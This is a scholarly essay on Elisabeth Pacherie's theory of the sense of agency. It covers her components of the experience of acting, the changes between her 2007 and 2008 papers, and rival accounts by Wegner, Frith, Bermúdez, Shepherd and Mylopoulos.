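Pacherie uses the cascade of intentions to explain what acting feels like. She assumes that this experience comes from the processes that plan and control action, so each part of it should come from one or more of the cascade's three levels.

In 2008 Pacherie listed thirteen components of the experience of acting, drawn from other people's work, and noted that the list was incomplete. They are awareness of a goal, of an intention to act, of starting to act and of one's movements; the senses of activity, mental effort, physical effort and control; and the experiences of authorship, intentionality, purposiveness, freedom and mental causation. Some of these probably overlap. Someone who experiences an action as purposive is presumably also aware of a goal, and it is hard to say how an experience of intentionality would differ from one of mental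 causation.

### From thirteen facets to a taxonomy

Pacherie limits her account to physical actions, in which a person moves her body and so changes something outside it. She sets aside mental actions, such as trying to remember a name.

She also sets aside the long-term sense of agency. This includes a sense of one's capacity to act, apart from any particular action, and a kind of autobiography in which lasting goals connect past actions and future projects. She focuses on the occurrent sense of agency, which a person has while preparing or performing a particular action. A man who has just retired may lose much of his long-term sense of agency and still feel that he is the one making his breakfast.

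Finally, Pacherie concentrates on immersed awareness, the unreflective experience of someone absorbed in what they are doing. A pianist's awareness becomes detached if she watches herself as a listener would, or starts to examine her own thoughts and experiences as she plays. Concentrating on immersed awareness makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an experimenter who asks the pianist whether she feels in control invites her to reflect, and her answer may then describe a detached experience.

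Pacherie distinguishes parts even within the immersed experience of a single physical action, and sorts them by what they are about. Awareness of action is about the action itself, and consists of awareness of what one is doing and of how one is doing it. The sense of agency is about the agent, and consists of the senses of intentional causation, initiation and control. At this stage, she leaves open whether the parts can occur separately.

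| Component | What the person experiences | Proposed source |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of action: what | Her goal, and sometimes her reasons for pursuing it | The P-intention for the immediate goal, the D-intention for the wider goal and the reasons |
| Awareness of action: how | Her means, including her movements | Mainly predictions at the level of the P-intention, compared with what she sees or hears |
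| Sense of agency: intentional causation | Her intention causing her action, or her movement causing its effect | A process that binds movement to effect, using weighted prediction and weighted feedback |
| Sense of agency: initiation | Having started to move in accordance with her intention | The binding of her intention to the onset of the movement, when inhibition ends |
| Sense of agency: being in control | The action going as it should | A match between desired, predicted and actual states at all three levels |
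| Sense of agency: having to exert control | Effort to keep the action on course | The corrections that mismatches require |

### Awareness of what one is doing, and how

If someone asked a woman reaching for a doorknob what she was doing, she would usually say that she was leaving her office to go to a seminar, not that she was opening a door. From her P-intention alone, she could say only that she was opening the door. She might open it for another purpose, such as finding out what made a noise in the corridor, and she could also leave for the seminar by jumping out of the window. Her wider purpose of going to the seminar is part of her D-intention. Because a D-intention can result from conscious deliberation, it may also give her access to her reasons.

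Pacherie calls the awareness that comes from P-intentions thin and the awareness that comes from D-intentions thick. The two can differ greatly, as in an example she borrows from Kevin Falvey. A man sitting on the couch with a newspaper tells a friend he won't go for a walk because he is making bread. This is true because the dough is rising, but nothing he is doing at that moment would reveal it.

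M-intentions also have goals, but Pacherie doubts that people are aware of them. In one experiment she cites, people pointed at a green target and had to follow it if it jumped, but stop if it changed colour. When the target did both, some of their fast movements followed it to its new position although they should have stopped. The participants were surprised and frustrated, and Pacherie infers that they had not been aware of the goal guiding their movements. This inference is not secure, because a person who knew where her hand was going might be just as surprised to find that she could not stop it.

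What counts as a means depends on the level. Going to the kitchen is a means in the plan to get a glass of water, but once the woman gets up, it becomes her immediate goal and her steps become the means. Means and ends also relate differently in plans than in movements. Pacherie, following Alvin Goldman, notes that flipping a switch causes a light to go on, but raising a hand counts as a vote only by convention. A forward model of the arm can predict where the hand will go, but the D-intention handles whether the gesture will count as a vote.

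Jennifer Hornsby called an action intentionally basic for someone who can do it "just like that", without intentionally doing something else in order to do it. A trill is basic for a professional pianist but not for a beginner. Pacherie suggests that people have little awareness of how they do what is basic for them, so they are less aware of their movements when they are skilled. Someone who reaches for a cookie jar on the top shelf knows that she is raising her arm but could say almost nothing about how she does it.

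Errors make people more aware of their movements. Marc Jeannerod and his colleagues asked people to draw a line to a target while their hand was out of sight and a computer bent the line they saw on a screen. When the bend was small, people corrected for it without noticing, and reported that their hand had gone where the line went. Once the bend passed about 14 degrees on average, they began to correct deliberately. Jeannerod thought they had noticed a conflict between the line they saw and where they felt their arm was. Pacherie thinks they more likely noticed that the line differed from what they had expected to see.

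She bases this on an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Marcel. He vibrated a tendon at people's elbows, which made them feel that their unseen arm was somewhere it was not. He then asked them to move that hand to a light. In the important trials, the light was to the left of the hand but to the right of where the hand seemed to be. Before moving, people drew a movement to the right. Their hands correctly went left, but afterwards 60 to 70 per cent of them again drew a movement to the right. Pacherie argues that if people can miss such a large conflict with the signals from the arm, a much smaller one probably did not alert Jeannerod's participants. The two cases are not quite parallel, because the vibration had corrupted the signals from the arm and the brain may therefore have given them less weight. Pacherie limits her conclusion to actions with an external target. When the aim is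 the movement itself, as in practising a dance step, she expects feelings from the body to matter much more.

### The sense of intentional causation

Pacherie uses the term intentional causation for two feelings, one at a lower level and one at a higher level. Suppose a woman presses a switch and the hall light comes on. At the lower level, she feels that her pressing turned on the light. At the higher level, she may also feel that her intention to press the switch made her finger move.

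Her mechanism is for the lower level. She follows the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard in connecting this feeling with the temporal binding of an action to its effect. Haggard and James Moore had suggested that the brain combines a prediction of the effect with sensory evidence that it occurred, and gives each a weight that depends on its reliability. The simplest rule of this kind is

weight of prediction = reliability of prediction ÷ (reliability of prediction + reliability of feedback).

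The rest of the weight goes to the feedback. Suppose the woman's view of the hall light has a reliability of 9. On her first day she has almost no idea what the switch does, so her prediction has a reliability of 1 and receives a tenth of the weight. After a year its reliability is also 9, and it receives half. The numbers are invented, and Pacherie states no formula, but they show how the sources of the feeling could change. On the first day the feeling depends almost entirely on the light coming on just after the press. Later it depends partly on the prediction, which may be why a well-learned action can produce some binding even when the effect doesn't occur.

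Pacherie describes the process as a comparison of weighted predictions with weighted feedback, but early in learning there is hardly any prediction to compare. People can therefore have a sense of intentional causation for effects they neither intended nor foresaw. They also show temporal binding when they watch someone else press a button, so Pacherie concludes that the sense of intentional causation is probably necessary for the sense of agency but cannot be sufficient.

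The higher-level feeling matters more to the dispute about conscious will, but Pacherie's account of it is less detailed. Daniel Wegner and Nicholas Humphrey held that people infer this feeling when they see that an action matches a prior intention. Pacherie accepts that such a match can contribute to the feeling of being the author, but denies that it is the main source, because people also feel that they are the author of impulsive and routine actions that followed no conscious intention. But she proposes no separate mechanism for the feeling that an intention causes a movement.

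Some philosophers deny that people feel their mental states causing their actions. Bayne reports that Timothy O'Connor, Terence Horgan and others cannot find this feeling in their own experience. They experience their movements as carrying out their intentions and as coming from themselves, but not as effects of their mental states. One argument for their view is that if addiction feels abnormal because addicts feel their mental states causing their behaviour, then ordinary action cannot involve the same feeling. Bayne replies that addicts may feel moved by their urges, whereas in ordinary action people may feel moved by their intentions.

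Bayne has some sympathy with the doubters, but he describes a case that counts against them. In an imagined world, people's movements always match their experiences of acting, by divine arrangement or cosmic coincidence, but there is no causal connection between the two. It seems clear to him that the experience of acting would be misleading in some way there. If so, ordinary experience apparently does include causation. The case leaves open, though, whether the cause we experience is an intention or oneself. O'Connor and Horgan could reply that the illusion would be about the person and not her intentions, since she too would no longer be the source of her movements.

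### The sense of initiation

As Pacherie uses the term, the sense of initiation requires both an awareness that one's body has begun to move and a feeling that one began to move in accordance with one's intention. A man whose leg jerks as he falls asleep may have the awareness without the feeling.

Pacherie explains the sense of initiation by a sequence that starts with a P-intention. While the woman at the draining board prepares to reach for her glass, an inhibitory process keeps the movement from happening too early. Her forward model predicts what the prepared movement would bring about. When the prediction matches what she wants, she becomes aware of intending to move, and the match also releases the inhibition. The movement can then go ahead, and she becomes aware that it is starting. Her brain binds these two kinds of awareness together, which produces the sense of initiation.

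Pacherie presents much of this as speculation. People date both their intention and the start of their movement slightly before the movement begins. Some patients with parietal lobe damage can report when they started to move but not when they first intended to. These findings suggest that the two kinds of awareness are distinct and arise close together in time. They do not show that the brain binds the two together, or that people experience the binding.

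In this account, a person becomes aware of the intention only after the system has prepared a movement and checked it. The intention itself comes earlier, because it supplies the goal for the check. Anyone who uses Pacherie's model to interpret Benjamin Libet's experiments has to distinguish the intention from the awareness of it.

Laboratory tasks usually involve a single key press, but pouring a drink takes several steps: lifting the bottle, pouring, putting it down, picking up the glass and bringing it to one's lips. People begin such a sequence before computing the commands for the later steps. Each step needs its own check and release from inhibition at the right moment. Pacherie therefore expects people to experience initiation several times during the action, not just at the beginning.

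Pacherie's account has trouble with the smoker who reaches for her cigarettes without a P-intention. If the sense of initiation binds a P-intention to a movement, the smoker cannot have it when she begins to reach, yet she may still feel, faintly, that she is doing something. Pacherie objected to Wegner that people feel a sense of agency for actions they did not consciously intend beforehand. The same objection applies to initiation if every sense of agency must include it. Pacherie calls initiation an important component but does not say that it is always necessary. If it is not, the smoker's faint feeling of agency would have to come from another source.

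### The sense of control

An action may stop feeling like one's own after one has started it. If a driver turns onto an icy road and the car begins to slide, he may feel less and less that he is steering, even though he began the turn. Pacherie concludes that the sense of agency also includes a sense of control, and that the phrase covers two different experiences.

The experience of acting includes two feelings about control. One is the feeling of being in control, which is strongest when everything happens just as the person expects and weakest when everything goes wrong and she feels powerless. The other is the feeling of having to exert control to keep an action on course, which people normally experience as effort. Usually, the stronger one feeling is, the weaker the other.

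The feeling of being in control combines three feelings, one for each level of intention. Each depends on how well the desired, predicted and actual states match. The woman fetching water has a sense of rational control if the steps of her plan succeed, and a sense of situational control if the glass fills as she expected. She can have one without the other, since she might pour perfectly but find the water too warm to drink, or spill half of it and still quench her thirst.

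Motor control contributes less to the feeling because people usually don't notice small errors in their movements. The comparisons at this level affect the feeling only when the errors are large, and even then the person learns only that something is wrong. If her plan or her handling of the situation fails, she can also be aware of what is wrong.

According to Pacherie, the overall feeling is a weighted result of the comparisons at all three levels, but she does not say what the weights are. Her account therefore does not predict whether a person will feel in control when a clumsy movement achieves its aim. To test the account, an experimenter would have to disturb one level at a time and measure how much the overall feeling changed.

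The feeling of having to exert control depends on how much correction the action needs. The effort is physical when someone lifts a heavy box, and mental when she reads in a noisy room or suppresses a habitual response. If she expects the difficulty, the effort is part of what she intends before she begins, as when a French driver in England reminds herself to keep left. When the difficulty is unexpected, the feeling of effort comes from error signals and the corrections that follow.

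Pacherie can use these two feelings to explain a puzzle that the philosopher Eddy Nahmias raised. An effortless action sometimes seems more fully one's own than any other, and sometimes hardly one's own at all. A fluent typist may feel strongly in control, because the words she wants, predicts and sees on the screen match without any correction. But she meets no resistance, so she lacks the contrast between what she wants and what the world allows, which would sharpen her sense of herself. Someone pushing a stalled car feels less in control, because the car does not go quite where he wants, but his effort leaves him in no doubt that he is acting.

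Each feeling strengthens the sense of agency separately, and an effortless action has a lot of one and very little of the other. This explains why both descriptions of effortless action can be right, but not why a typist might find one apt today and the other tomorrow. Pacherie suggests investigating attention, since the experience may depend on whether a person attends to her body or to her external goal.

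### The novice tennis player

A novice tennis player aims for the far corner of the court, and the ball lands there. She saw it leave her racket as she swung, so she has good evidence that her stroke sent it, and she feels that it did. But she does not feel in control of the shot. She has not yet learned how her swing affects the ball's flight, so her forward model could predict very little about where the ball would go.

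Pacherie uses this case to separate the sense of control from the sense of intentional causation. Both depend on comparing predictions with feedback, but reliable feedback can make up for a weak prediction only for the sense of intentional causation. The sense of control requires a strong prediction and an outcome that matches both the prediction and the goal. An experienced player who hits the same shot meets all these conditions and has both feelings.

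The example also shows that a match between the desired and actual states is not enough to make someone feel in control, since the novice's shot lands exactly where she wanted and she still lacks that feeling. Accurate prediction is not enough either. An expert may realise mid-swing that the ball is going into the net, and see it go exactly where she predicted, without feeling that she controlled the shot.

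Haggard defines the sense of agency as a feeling of control over what one does and over what happens in the world as a result. The novice is a difficult case for any measure that treats this feeling as a single quantity, because she might say that she made the ball go into the corner but didn't control where it went.

Pacherie describes what a novice typically feels but cites no experiment on novices. A sceptic could say that the player has no special feeling about her shot and merely knows that beginners get lucky. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could keep players' beliefs about their skill constant while varying how well they can predict where the ball will go.

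### What changed between the 2007 and 2008 papers

Pacherie had already published most of this analysis, with the same five main components, in *The Sense of Control and the Sense of Agency* (2007). The two papers overlapped in time, since the journal received the 2008 paper in July 2006 and she revised it in September 2007, five months after the 2007 paper appeared.

Besides renaming F-intentions as D-intentions, the 2008 paper added the weighting of prediction and feedback, the release of inhibition and the example of the tennis player. It also changed the conditions for feeling in control. In 2007 the feeling depended on a match between predicted and actual states, but in 2008 the desired state had to match as well. The added condition explains why an expert who correctly predicts that her ball will hit the net doesn't feel in control.

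Another change concerns what M-intentions contribute to experience. In 2007 Pacherie gave the sense of purpose three sources: the person's plan, the P-intention and the motor level. A woman who cannot remember why she went to the kitchen has lost her plan, but because of her P-intention she still knows that she meant to go there, so she does not feel like a sleepwalker who has just woken up. As for the motor level, Jerome Wakefield and Hubert Dreyfus had observed that people may at times not know what they are doing, yet always seem to know that they are acting. Pacherie suggested that this minimal feeling arises when the motor comparators detect that movements and sensations fit together. The person has access only to the result of the comparison, which would explain why the experience has so little content.

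In her 2008 paper, Pacherie gives only two sources for awareness of what one is doing, the D-intention and the P-intention. This differs from her account of the minimal feeling of acting for some purpose partly because the question is different. One can have that feeling without knowing the purpose, so M-intentions could produce it without producing any awareness of a goal. But she does not account for the minimal feeling elsewhere in the 2008 paper. She says that M-intentions may play a role in the sense of agency, and the role she describes is in the sense of control, where motor signals have an effect only if something goes badly wrong.

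The absent-minded smoker's hand moves smoothly, so there is no large error for her to notice, and no P-intention has started the movement. She can still have the faint feeling of doing something on the 2007 account, but it is hard to say where that feeling would come from on the 2008 account. The earlier suggestion fits well with the rest of the later theory, and Pacherie gives no reason for leaving it out.

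In her 2007 paper, Pacherie also considers two alternatives that she leaves out of the 2008 paper. One is that people know they are acting because they feel their bodies move. Pacherie points out that a patient with a delusion of control feels his arm move but still denies that he is the agent. Conversely, Ian Waterman, who lost all feeling of his body's position below the neck through nerve damage, has to look to find out where his limbs are but knows when he has acted. Feelings from the body therefore seem neither sufficient nor necessary for the sense of agency.

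The other possibility is that beliefs come first, so that people feel in control because they think they are. A study by Thomas Shultz and his colleagues seems to support this. They made children's legs jerk with a reflex hammer and asked the children whether they had meant to move them. Three-year-olds said yes and five-year-olds said no. Presumably the jerk felt much the same at both ages, so perhaps the older children had learned that people cannot control reflexes.

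Pacherie replies that three-year-olds do not yet understand what an intention is. They tend to say that someone who did something by accident meant to do it if he liked the result. They may therefore hear "Did you mean to move your leg?" as a question about whether the leg moved. Older children understand the question and can consult their experience to answer it. This is plausible, but it shows only that the study is compatible with her view, since learning about reflexes would also explain the change. She does allow beliefs a secondary role. They can draw attention to faint experiences and determine how a person interprets ambiguous ones.

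### The missing place of freedom

Twelve of the thirteen facets fit the 2008 scheme fairly well, although Pacherie does not assign them one by one. Awareness of a goal and the experience of purposiveness belong with awareness of what one is doing, and awareness of movements belongs with awareness of how one is doing it. Awareness of an intention to act and awareness of initiation are both part of her account of the sense of initiation. The experiences of intentionality and mental causation belong with intentional causation, and the two kinds of effort belong with control. Authorship is her name for the sense of agency as a whole. The sense of activity fits least well, because it resembles the minimal feeling of acting she described in 2007.

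Pacherie lists the experience of freedom at the beginning of the paper but does not return to it. The term here means the experience of having open options and of the choice being up to oneself.

Ordinary cases give some reason to treat the feeling of freedom as distinct from the other components, at least until somebody shows how to build it from them. A man who hands his wallet to a robber feels that he is moving his arm, that he started the movement when he intended to, and that he is in full control of it, but he may not feel free. A woman choosing between two doors may feel quite free and then have very little sense of control when the handle sticks. These cases are imagined, and a documented dissociation would be better evidence.

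Pacherie narrowed her subject, which may explain part of the omission. She set aside mental actions, which include making a decision; long-term agency, which includes the sense that one is generally able to choose; and detachment, which is needed to wonder whether one could have done otherwise. She does not give this as her reason, and it would not cover every case. Bayne imagines someone who wakes to the smell of smoke, forces open the bedroom door and has to decide which way to turn in the corridor. That person deliberates only briefly and experiences the decision to go right as "up to you" during a physical escape.

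Bayne includes acting freely among the basic experiences of agency, along with acting, control and effort, and he discusses it separately from the experience of causation. He does not claim to know what the experience of acting freely represents. Galen Strawson describes a sense of "radical, absolute, buck-stopping up-to-me-ness", and some philosophers think people experience their choices as undetermined, though compatibilists usually deny this. Bayne also wonders whether they could, because the experience would have to represent a choice as not determined by anything physical, and he finds it far from obvious that experience can contain that sort of negation.

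Accounting for the feeling of freedom would take more than adding another component to Pacherie's scheme. She explains most of the sense of agency through comparisons between predictions and what then happens, but an option that a person does not take has no outcome to compare. The comparison between desired and predicted states is the best candidate for explaining the feeling of freedom, because it can help a person select among possible actions before moving. If a person were choosing between two doors, it would indicate which one better suits their purpose. But the feeling of freedom also includes a sense that they could take the other door, and a comparator has no obvious way of producing that sense.

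Pacherie's later work does not clearly fill the gap. In *Time to act* (2015), she argued that experiences of agency last as long as the action and change as it unfolds, both in scale, becoming more or less fine-grained, and in tense. For the woman at her desk, a thought about getting some water later would give way to an experience of picking up this glass now. A feeling of open options would come early in this sequence, before she has chosen. But the paper's abstract, which lists the ways these experiences change, does not mention freedom.

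Bayne and Pacherie's 2014 chapter in *Consciousness and agency* distinguishes a descriptive project, which characterises people's everyday experience of agency and their beliefs about it, from a genetic project, which explains how the mind produces them. If people ordinarily feel free, a complete description would have to include that feeling, and a genetic account would have to explain it. This does not, however, give the feeling of freedom a place in the taxonomy.

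The projects Pacherie described to Derchi in 2019 were on other topics: highly skilled action, the sense of agency when people act together, and commitments between humans and robots. The publisher's summary of *Agency* does not mention the experience of freedom either.

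## Rival accounts of where the feeling of agency comes from

Pacherie traces the feeling of agency mostly to the processes that prepare and control a movement, and partly to people's later interpretation of what they did. Other theorists rely on only one of these sources, combine them differently, or deny that there is a separate feeling to explain. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), which pools behavioural and brain-imaging studies, still describes the field as divided between theories of motor prediction and theories of retrospective inference.

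### Authorship as an inference

Daniel Wegner thought that people infer that they caused an action in much the same way as they infer any other cause. A man who sees a ball fly at a window and the glass break concludes that the ball broke it, because the ball arrived first, balls break windows, and nothing else was near. Mylopoulos and Shepherd's *Agentive Phenomenology* describes how Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation applies similar reasoning to a person's own thoughts. On this theory, a person feels that he willed an action if he was aware of a thought about it beforehand (priority), the thought fits the action (consistency), and he notices no other likely cause (exclusivity). The thought need not have caused anything, since Wegner believed that the real causes are unconscious processes in the brain.

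This theory explains why someone may feel responsible for another person's movement if the right thought happens to occur to her, and why she may disown her own movement if no such thought occurs. Wegner's experiments seemed to produce both errors in healthy people. The theory also needs no special signal of agency, because people have to be able to recognise causes anyway.

Pacherie argues that Wegner's conditions are neither necessary for a sense of agency, since impulsive actions also feel like one's own, nor sufficient. On sufficiency she relies on Eddy Nahmias, who pointed out that all three conditions can hold without a person experiencing herself as the agent. Suppose an actor thinks about crying and tears come at once. The thought came before the tears and matches them, and he knows of no other cause, but he may still feel that they came on their own.

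A follower of Wegner could reply that the actor has learned that thoughts do not usually bring on tears. This is plausible, but it adds a fourth condition, knowledge of what thoughts can cause. Impulsive actions are harder for the follower to explain. He or she would have to say that a thought occurred but was too faint to remember, which is difficult to test.

Pacherie also cites an experiment by Patrick Haggard and Sam Clark. Participants intended to press a button that caused a tone, but on some trials a magnetic pulse to the brain moved their finger first. The tone still followed, but temporal binding did not occur. Pacherie concludes that an intention followed by the right effect is not enough to produce a feeling of agency. But the pulse is an obvious rival cause of the movement, so exclusivity fails. Wegner would therefore also expect people not to feel that they had acted.

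The more important disagreement is about timing. Pacherie agrees with Haggard that the sense of agency is mostly a "preconstruction". She holds that the brain links an immediate intention with the predicted consequences of a movement while preparing that movement. Wegner holds that the person makes the link after observing an action, by connecting it with an earlier thought.

### Motor signals alone

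Chris Frith's first explanation of delusions of control resembled Wegner's theory. He proposed that the brain compares conscious intentions with the actions that follow, and that patients with these delusions have lost awareness of their intentions. Frith thought this comparison was unconscious, whereas Wegner's inference uses thoughts the person is aware of. Frith later gave up this explanation because the patients can follow an experimenter's instructions and correct their own errors, which requires comparing what they intended with what happened.

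In 2000 Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert proposed that a patient with delusions of control is normally aware of her goal, of her intention to move and of having moved, but not of having initiated the movement. They argued that awareness of initiation depends on the forward model's prediction of what the movement will feel like. In the general form of this account, a movement is classed as self-produced if the feedback matches the prediction and as externally caused if it doesn't.

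The account does not require a separate mechanism for the sense of agency, because the brain needs comparators for motor control anyway. It also explains why delusions of control accompany other signs of poor prediction. Touches that people produce themselves usually feel weaker, but this effect is smaller in patients with these delusions. Those with more severe symptoms are also worse at recognising their own movements on a screen.

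Mylopoulos and Shepherd doubt that comparators can explain the feeling of agency, even if they explain motor control. People perceive a tone as weaker if they believe they caused it, even when the forward model should make the same prediction whatever they believe. Comparators also receive several kinds of feedback, and the account does not specify which matters. People without feeling in their limbs seem to rely on sight, while in other experiments feelings from the joints play a central role. And a person could judge whether a hand on a screen is moving like her own even if someone else were moving her hand, so success at this task may not measure a feeling of agency.

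When everything matches the prediction, the comparator has no error to signal, so the account also has to explain how the absence of a signal produces a positive feeling. Pacherie has to explain this too, because she also attributes the feeling of being in control to matches.

Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, distinguish agency over one's movements from agency over events in the surroundings, such as a tone. The evidence about beliefs concerns a tone, so it might not count against a comparator account of agency over movements. But Christensen and Grünbaum argue that a simpler theory explains agency over movements equally well. On this theory, people feel that they are moving because the brain has issued a motor command, without any comparison. Manos Tsakiris and Haggard had found some evidence that the command itself plays a role, since self-produced sensations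 were weaker even when the motor system could not predict their details. They suggested that issuing a command weakens sensations by a fixed amount and that an accurate prediction weakens them further.

A command signal could explain the bare feeling of moving, but not why people feel more in control when a movement goes well. A theory that explains this must include a measure of how well the movement succeeded. Glenn Carruthers, who had defended a version of the comparator model, later noted that researchers were growing uneasy about it and developed an account based on the mind's monitoring of its own processes.

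### Bodily sensation and its absence

Another proposal is that people recognise their own actions by how they receive information about them. Someone can see her own arm move or another person's, but she can feel only her own from the inside. Pacherie cites delusions of control and Ian Waterman's loss of bodily feeling against this idea. She also objects that when people aim at something outside the body, their feelings of movement are too vague to identify a particular action. If a woman stirs a pot while watching her husband chop onions, she cannot tell from a vague feeling of movement which of the two actions is hers.

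Frith suggested that a lack of bodily sensation may indicate a voluntary action. The brain weakens sensations it has predicted, so a movement that produces little sensation is probably one's own. Pacherie allows that this could contribute to the feeling of agency, but notes that people presumably also lack such sensations when they are sitting still. Frith could answer that the cue is a lack of sensation while the person sees her arm moving. This would distinguish acting from sitting still, but the brain would then also need information about the movement, and the lack of sensation would be one cue among several.

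### Combining motor signals with interpretation

In *Narrators and comparators* (2007), Bayne and Pacherie combined the two kinds of theory. They argued that comparators explain a person's experience of doing something, while the "narrator" helps to explain her judgments about what she has done. The narrator is her understanding of herself, including her character, plans and reasons, which she uses to make sense of her behaviour. A man who knocks over a vase might experience the movement as his own but, because he thinks of himself as careful, judge that someone must have pushed him.

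The division between feeling and judgment explains how they can conflict, but beliefs may affect more than judgments. If believing that one caused a tone makes it seem weaker, interpretation has altered a perception. Bayne and Pacherie could reply that the loudness of a tone is not a feeling of agency. Pacherie also accepted in her 2007 paper that beliefs can settle how people interpret an ambiguous experience, so she did not entirely separate belief from experience.

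In 2008, Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen proposed a two-step model that also distinguishes a feeling of agency, which does not require concepts, from a judgment of agency, which does. But they deny that comparators are enough to explain either. In the first step, the brain produces the feeling by weighing many cues, including the motor command, the prediction, and what the person sees and feels. In the second, the person uses beliefs and other knowledge to turn the feeling into a judgment about who acted.

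Cue weighting can explain why sight matters more in one experiment and feelings from the joints in another. Mylopoulos and Shepherd object that nobody has a principled way to determine the weights for a given case. Without one, a theorist can choose weights to suit any result, so the model predicts nothing and may be unfalsifiable.

Proponents can meet this objection by measuring the reliability of each cue separately and weighting each cue by its share of the total reliability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sight has a reliability of 8 and feelings from the joints 2, so that sight receives 80 per cent of the weight. If dim light reduces the reliability of sight to 2, each receives half. The theory then predicts, before anyone runs the experiment, that disturbing the joint signals will affect the feeling of agency more in dim light. Pacherie needs a similar method for setting the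 weights that she leaves unspecified in her account of the sense of control.

Metacognitive accounts add a source of the feeling of agency that operates before the movement. Metacognition is the mind's monitoring of its own processes, as when someone who cannot recall a name feels sure that she knows it. Wenke, Fleming and Haggard asked people to press a left or right key in response to an arrow. Before each arrow, they showed another arrow, pointing the same way or the opposite way, that participants could not consciously see. A patch of colour followed each key press. Participants said they had more control over the colours that followed matching arrows, although they could not predict those colours any better. A later study found the same effect even when responses to matching arrows were slower, so people were not simply judging their control by their speed.

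Some researchers conclude that people feel more in control when they select an action easily. Mylopoulos and Shepherd suggest that the hidden arrow may instead have acted as a prediction of the movement, which the movement then matched. This reading fits Pacherie's theory well. If the first reading is right, her theory leaves out one source of the sense of control, which is how easy the action was to choose.

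### Explaining the feeling away

In *First Person Awareness of Agency*, Bermúdez (2018) asks what justifies someone in judging that she is acting. Many cognitive scientists would answer that she has a feeling of agency. Bermúdez finds this uninformative because he thinks evidence for a judgment has to be independent of the judgment. Experimenters often measure the feeling by asking people to judge whether they acted. He also rejects Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people know what they are doing without relying on any experience, just as they know that a knee is bent without noticing a tingle in it. He thinks judgments of agency rest on experiences simpler than a feeling of agency.

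Bermúdez begins with awareness of a movement and of its goal. He argues that these are not enough, citing the experiment in which people watched a delayed video of their own gloved hand and kept changing their minds about whose it was. They knew the goal was to keep two fingers tapping in turn, and they could feel their fingers moving, but he thinks the delay made it hard to connect the movement with the goal. He therefore adds awareness of an intention to reach the goal by making the movement.

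Haggard and Clark's participants had such an intention when the magnetic pulse moved their finger, but temporal binding disappeared. Bermúdez takes this to show that the intention was not enough, and proposes that the feeling of agency also requires awareness of being able to control the movement. He supports this with a study in which participants moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand. The experimenters sometimes rotated the hand's path by 25 or 50 degrees, and participants judged whose movement they saw less reliably as the rotation increased.

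The magnetic pulse does not show that control is the missing item. It also prevented participants from starting the movement themselves, so the missing item could just as well be Pacherie's sense of initiation. Bermúdez also counts the twitch as a goal-directed movement, which is doubtful because nothing directed it at the tone. If it was not goal-directed, the first item on his list was already missing.

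Bermúdez's account may also fail his own test of independence, because being aware that one controls a movement is already close to being aware that one is making it. He considers a similar worry about intentions, which some philosophers regard as mental acts. He replies that awareness of an intention is different in kind, since a person can wonder whether a movement is hers but not whether an intention she is aware of is hers. This reply does not work for control, because people can wonder whether they are controlling something.

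Pacherie's and Bermúdez's accounts are more alike than the word "deflationary" suggests. Both break the sense of agency down into simpler experiences, and neither needs an additional feeling of authorship. They disagree about which experiences make up the sense of agency. Pacherie includes the experiences of initiation and intentional causation.

Shepherd (2016), in *The Experience of Trying*, avoids the term "sense of agency" altogether. He shows that some researchers use it for voluntary control of a limb, some for control over an outside event, and others for the ability to tell one's own actions from other people's. He prefers to study narrower experiences, such as trying. A man lifting a heavy weight feels strain in his muscles and also experiences directing his arm to lift it. David Hume observed that someone whose leg has just become paralysed is as conscious of commanding the leg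 as a healthy person is.

Shepherd argues that comparators cannot explain the experience of trying. In one study, researchers paralysed themselves with drugs, stayed conscious, and tried to move. They felt strong effort, as if they were pushing something immensely heavy. When they tried to bend their fingers, they felt their fingers straighten slightly. Shepherd concludes that no matching process produces the experience of trying, and proposes instead that the brain activity behind it is part of the activity that directs the action.

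The study is strong evidence against an account that requires predictions to match feedback, but weaker evidence against Pacherie's. She attributes the feeling of having to exert control to mismatches, and a limb that does not move produces a very large mismatch, so her account predicts a feeling of great effort. The feeling of trying in an easy movement, when there is nothing to correct, is harder to explain on her account.

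Mylopoulos and Shepherd recommend retiring the term "sense of agency" and sorting experiences of acting into six groups: purposiveness, mineness, carrying out an intention, perceiving the action, assessing it, and freedom. They include freedom although they report no consensus on whether it is a separate experience or even exists. Shepherd has since returned to the term in a forthcoming paper, *Salvaging the "sense of agency"*, which connects it with metacognitive feelings.

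### A distinctive experience of acting

Jesse Prinz goes further than Bermúdez, holding that being moved by something else has a special feel and that controlling a movement has none. On his view, a patient with an anarchic hand has gained a feeling of passivity rather than lost a feeling of agency. Thor Grünbaum accepts that acting feels different from being moved, but thinks intentions, expectations and perceptions account for the difference.

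Mylopoulos (2022), in *The Proprietary Nature of Agentive Experience*, argues against both. She does not rely on introspection alone, because it cannot settle a dispute between someone who finds a feeling of agency and someone who doesn't. Against Prinz, she points out that the experience of acting varies in several ways. For example, people feel that they are the author when they write their name with either hand, but they feel more in control with their usual hand. Prinz could answer that the clumsy hand feels partly out of control and the practised one feels like nothing in particular. If there is a feeling of authorship, her example shows that it can vary separately from the feeling of control, but Prinz denies that there is such a feeling.

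Her reply to Grünbaum is stronger. The movements of an anarchic hand presumably produce the same kinds of bodily sensation as ordinary reaching, but the patient does not experience the movements as her own, so sensations cannot be the whole explanation. Mylopoulos argues that adding the experience of trying does not help, because people experience themselves as doing things and not just as trying to do them. Uriah Kriegel had compared doing and trying with seeing and hallucinating, which can feel the same although only one is accurate. Mylopoulos responds that even a person who hallucinates seems to herself to be seeing. Likewise, a person who fails to move may seem to herself to be acting, and the theory has to explain that appearance.

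Mylopoulos suggests that the experience of authorship is a mental state that represents oneself as performing the action. In her account, the experience of control is produced separately, by metacognition, which assesses how well the action is going. She thinks this may fit experts absorbed in a performance, who seem to be less aware of themselves as authors while still feeling fully in control. Pacherie, by contrast, treats authorship as a compound experience that control contributes to.

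### Where the predictions differ

The expectations for Pacherie below follow from her 2008 scheme, though she does not state all of them herself.

| Case to test | What the rival theory predicts | What Pacherie's scheme predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A fitting thought comes just before a movement the person did not prepare | Wegner: she feels that she acted, unless she notices another cause | She lacks the sense of initiation, so any feeling of agency is weak |
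| Someone's belief about who caused an effect changes, but the movement and feedback do not | Comparators alone: the feeling stays the same | The feeling may change, especially if the experience is ambiguous |
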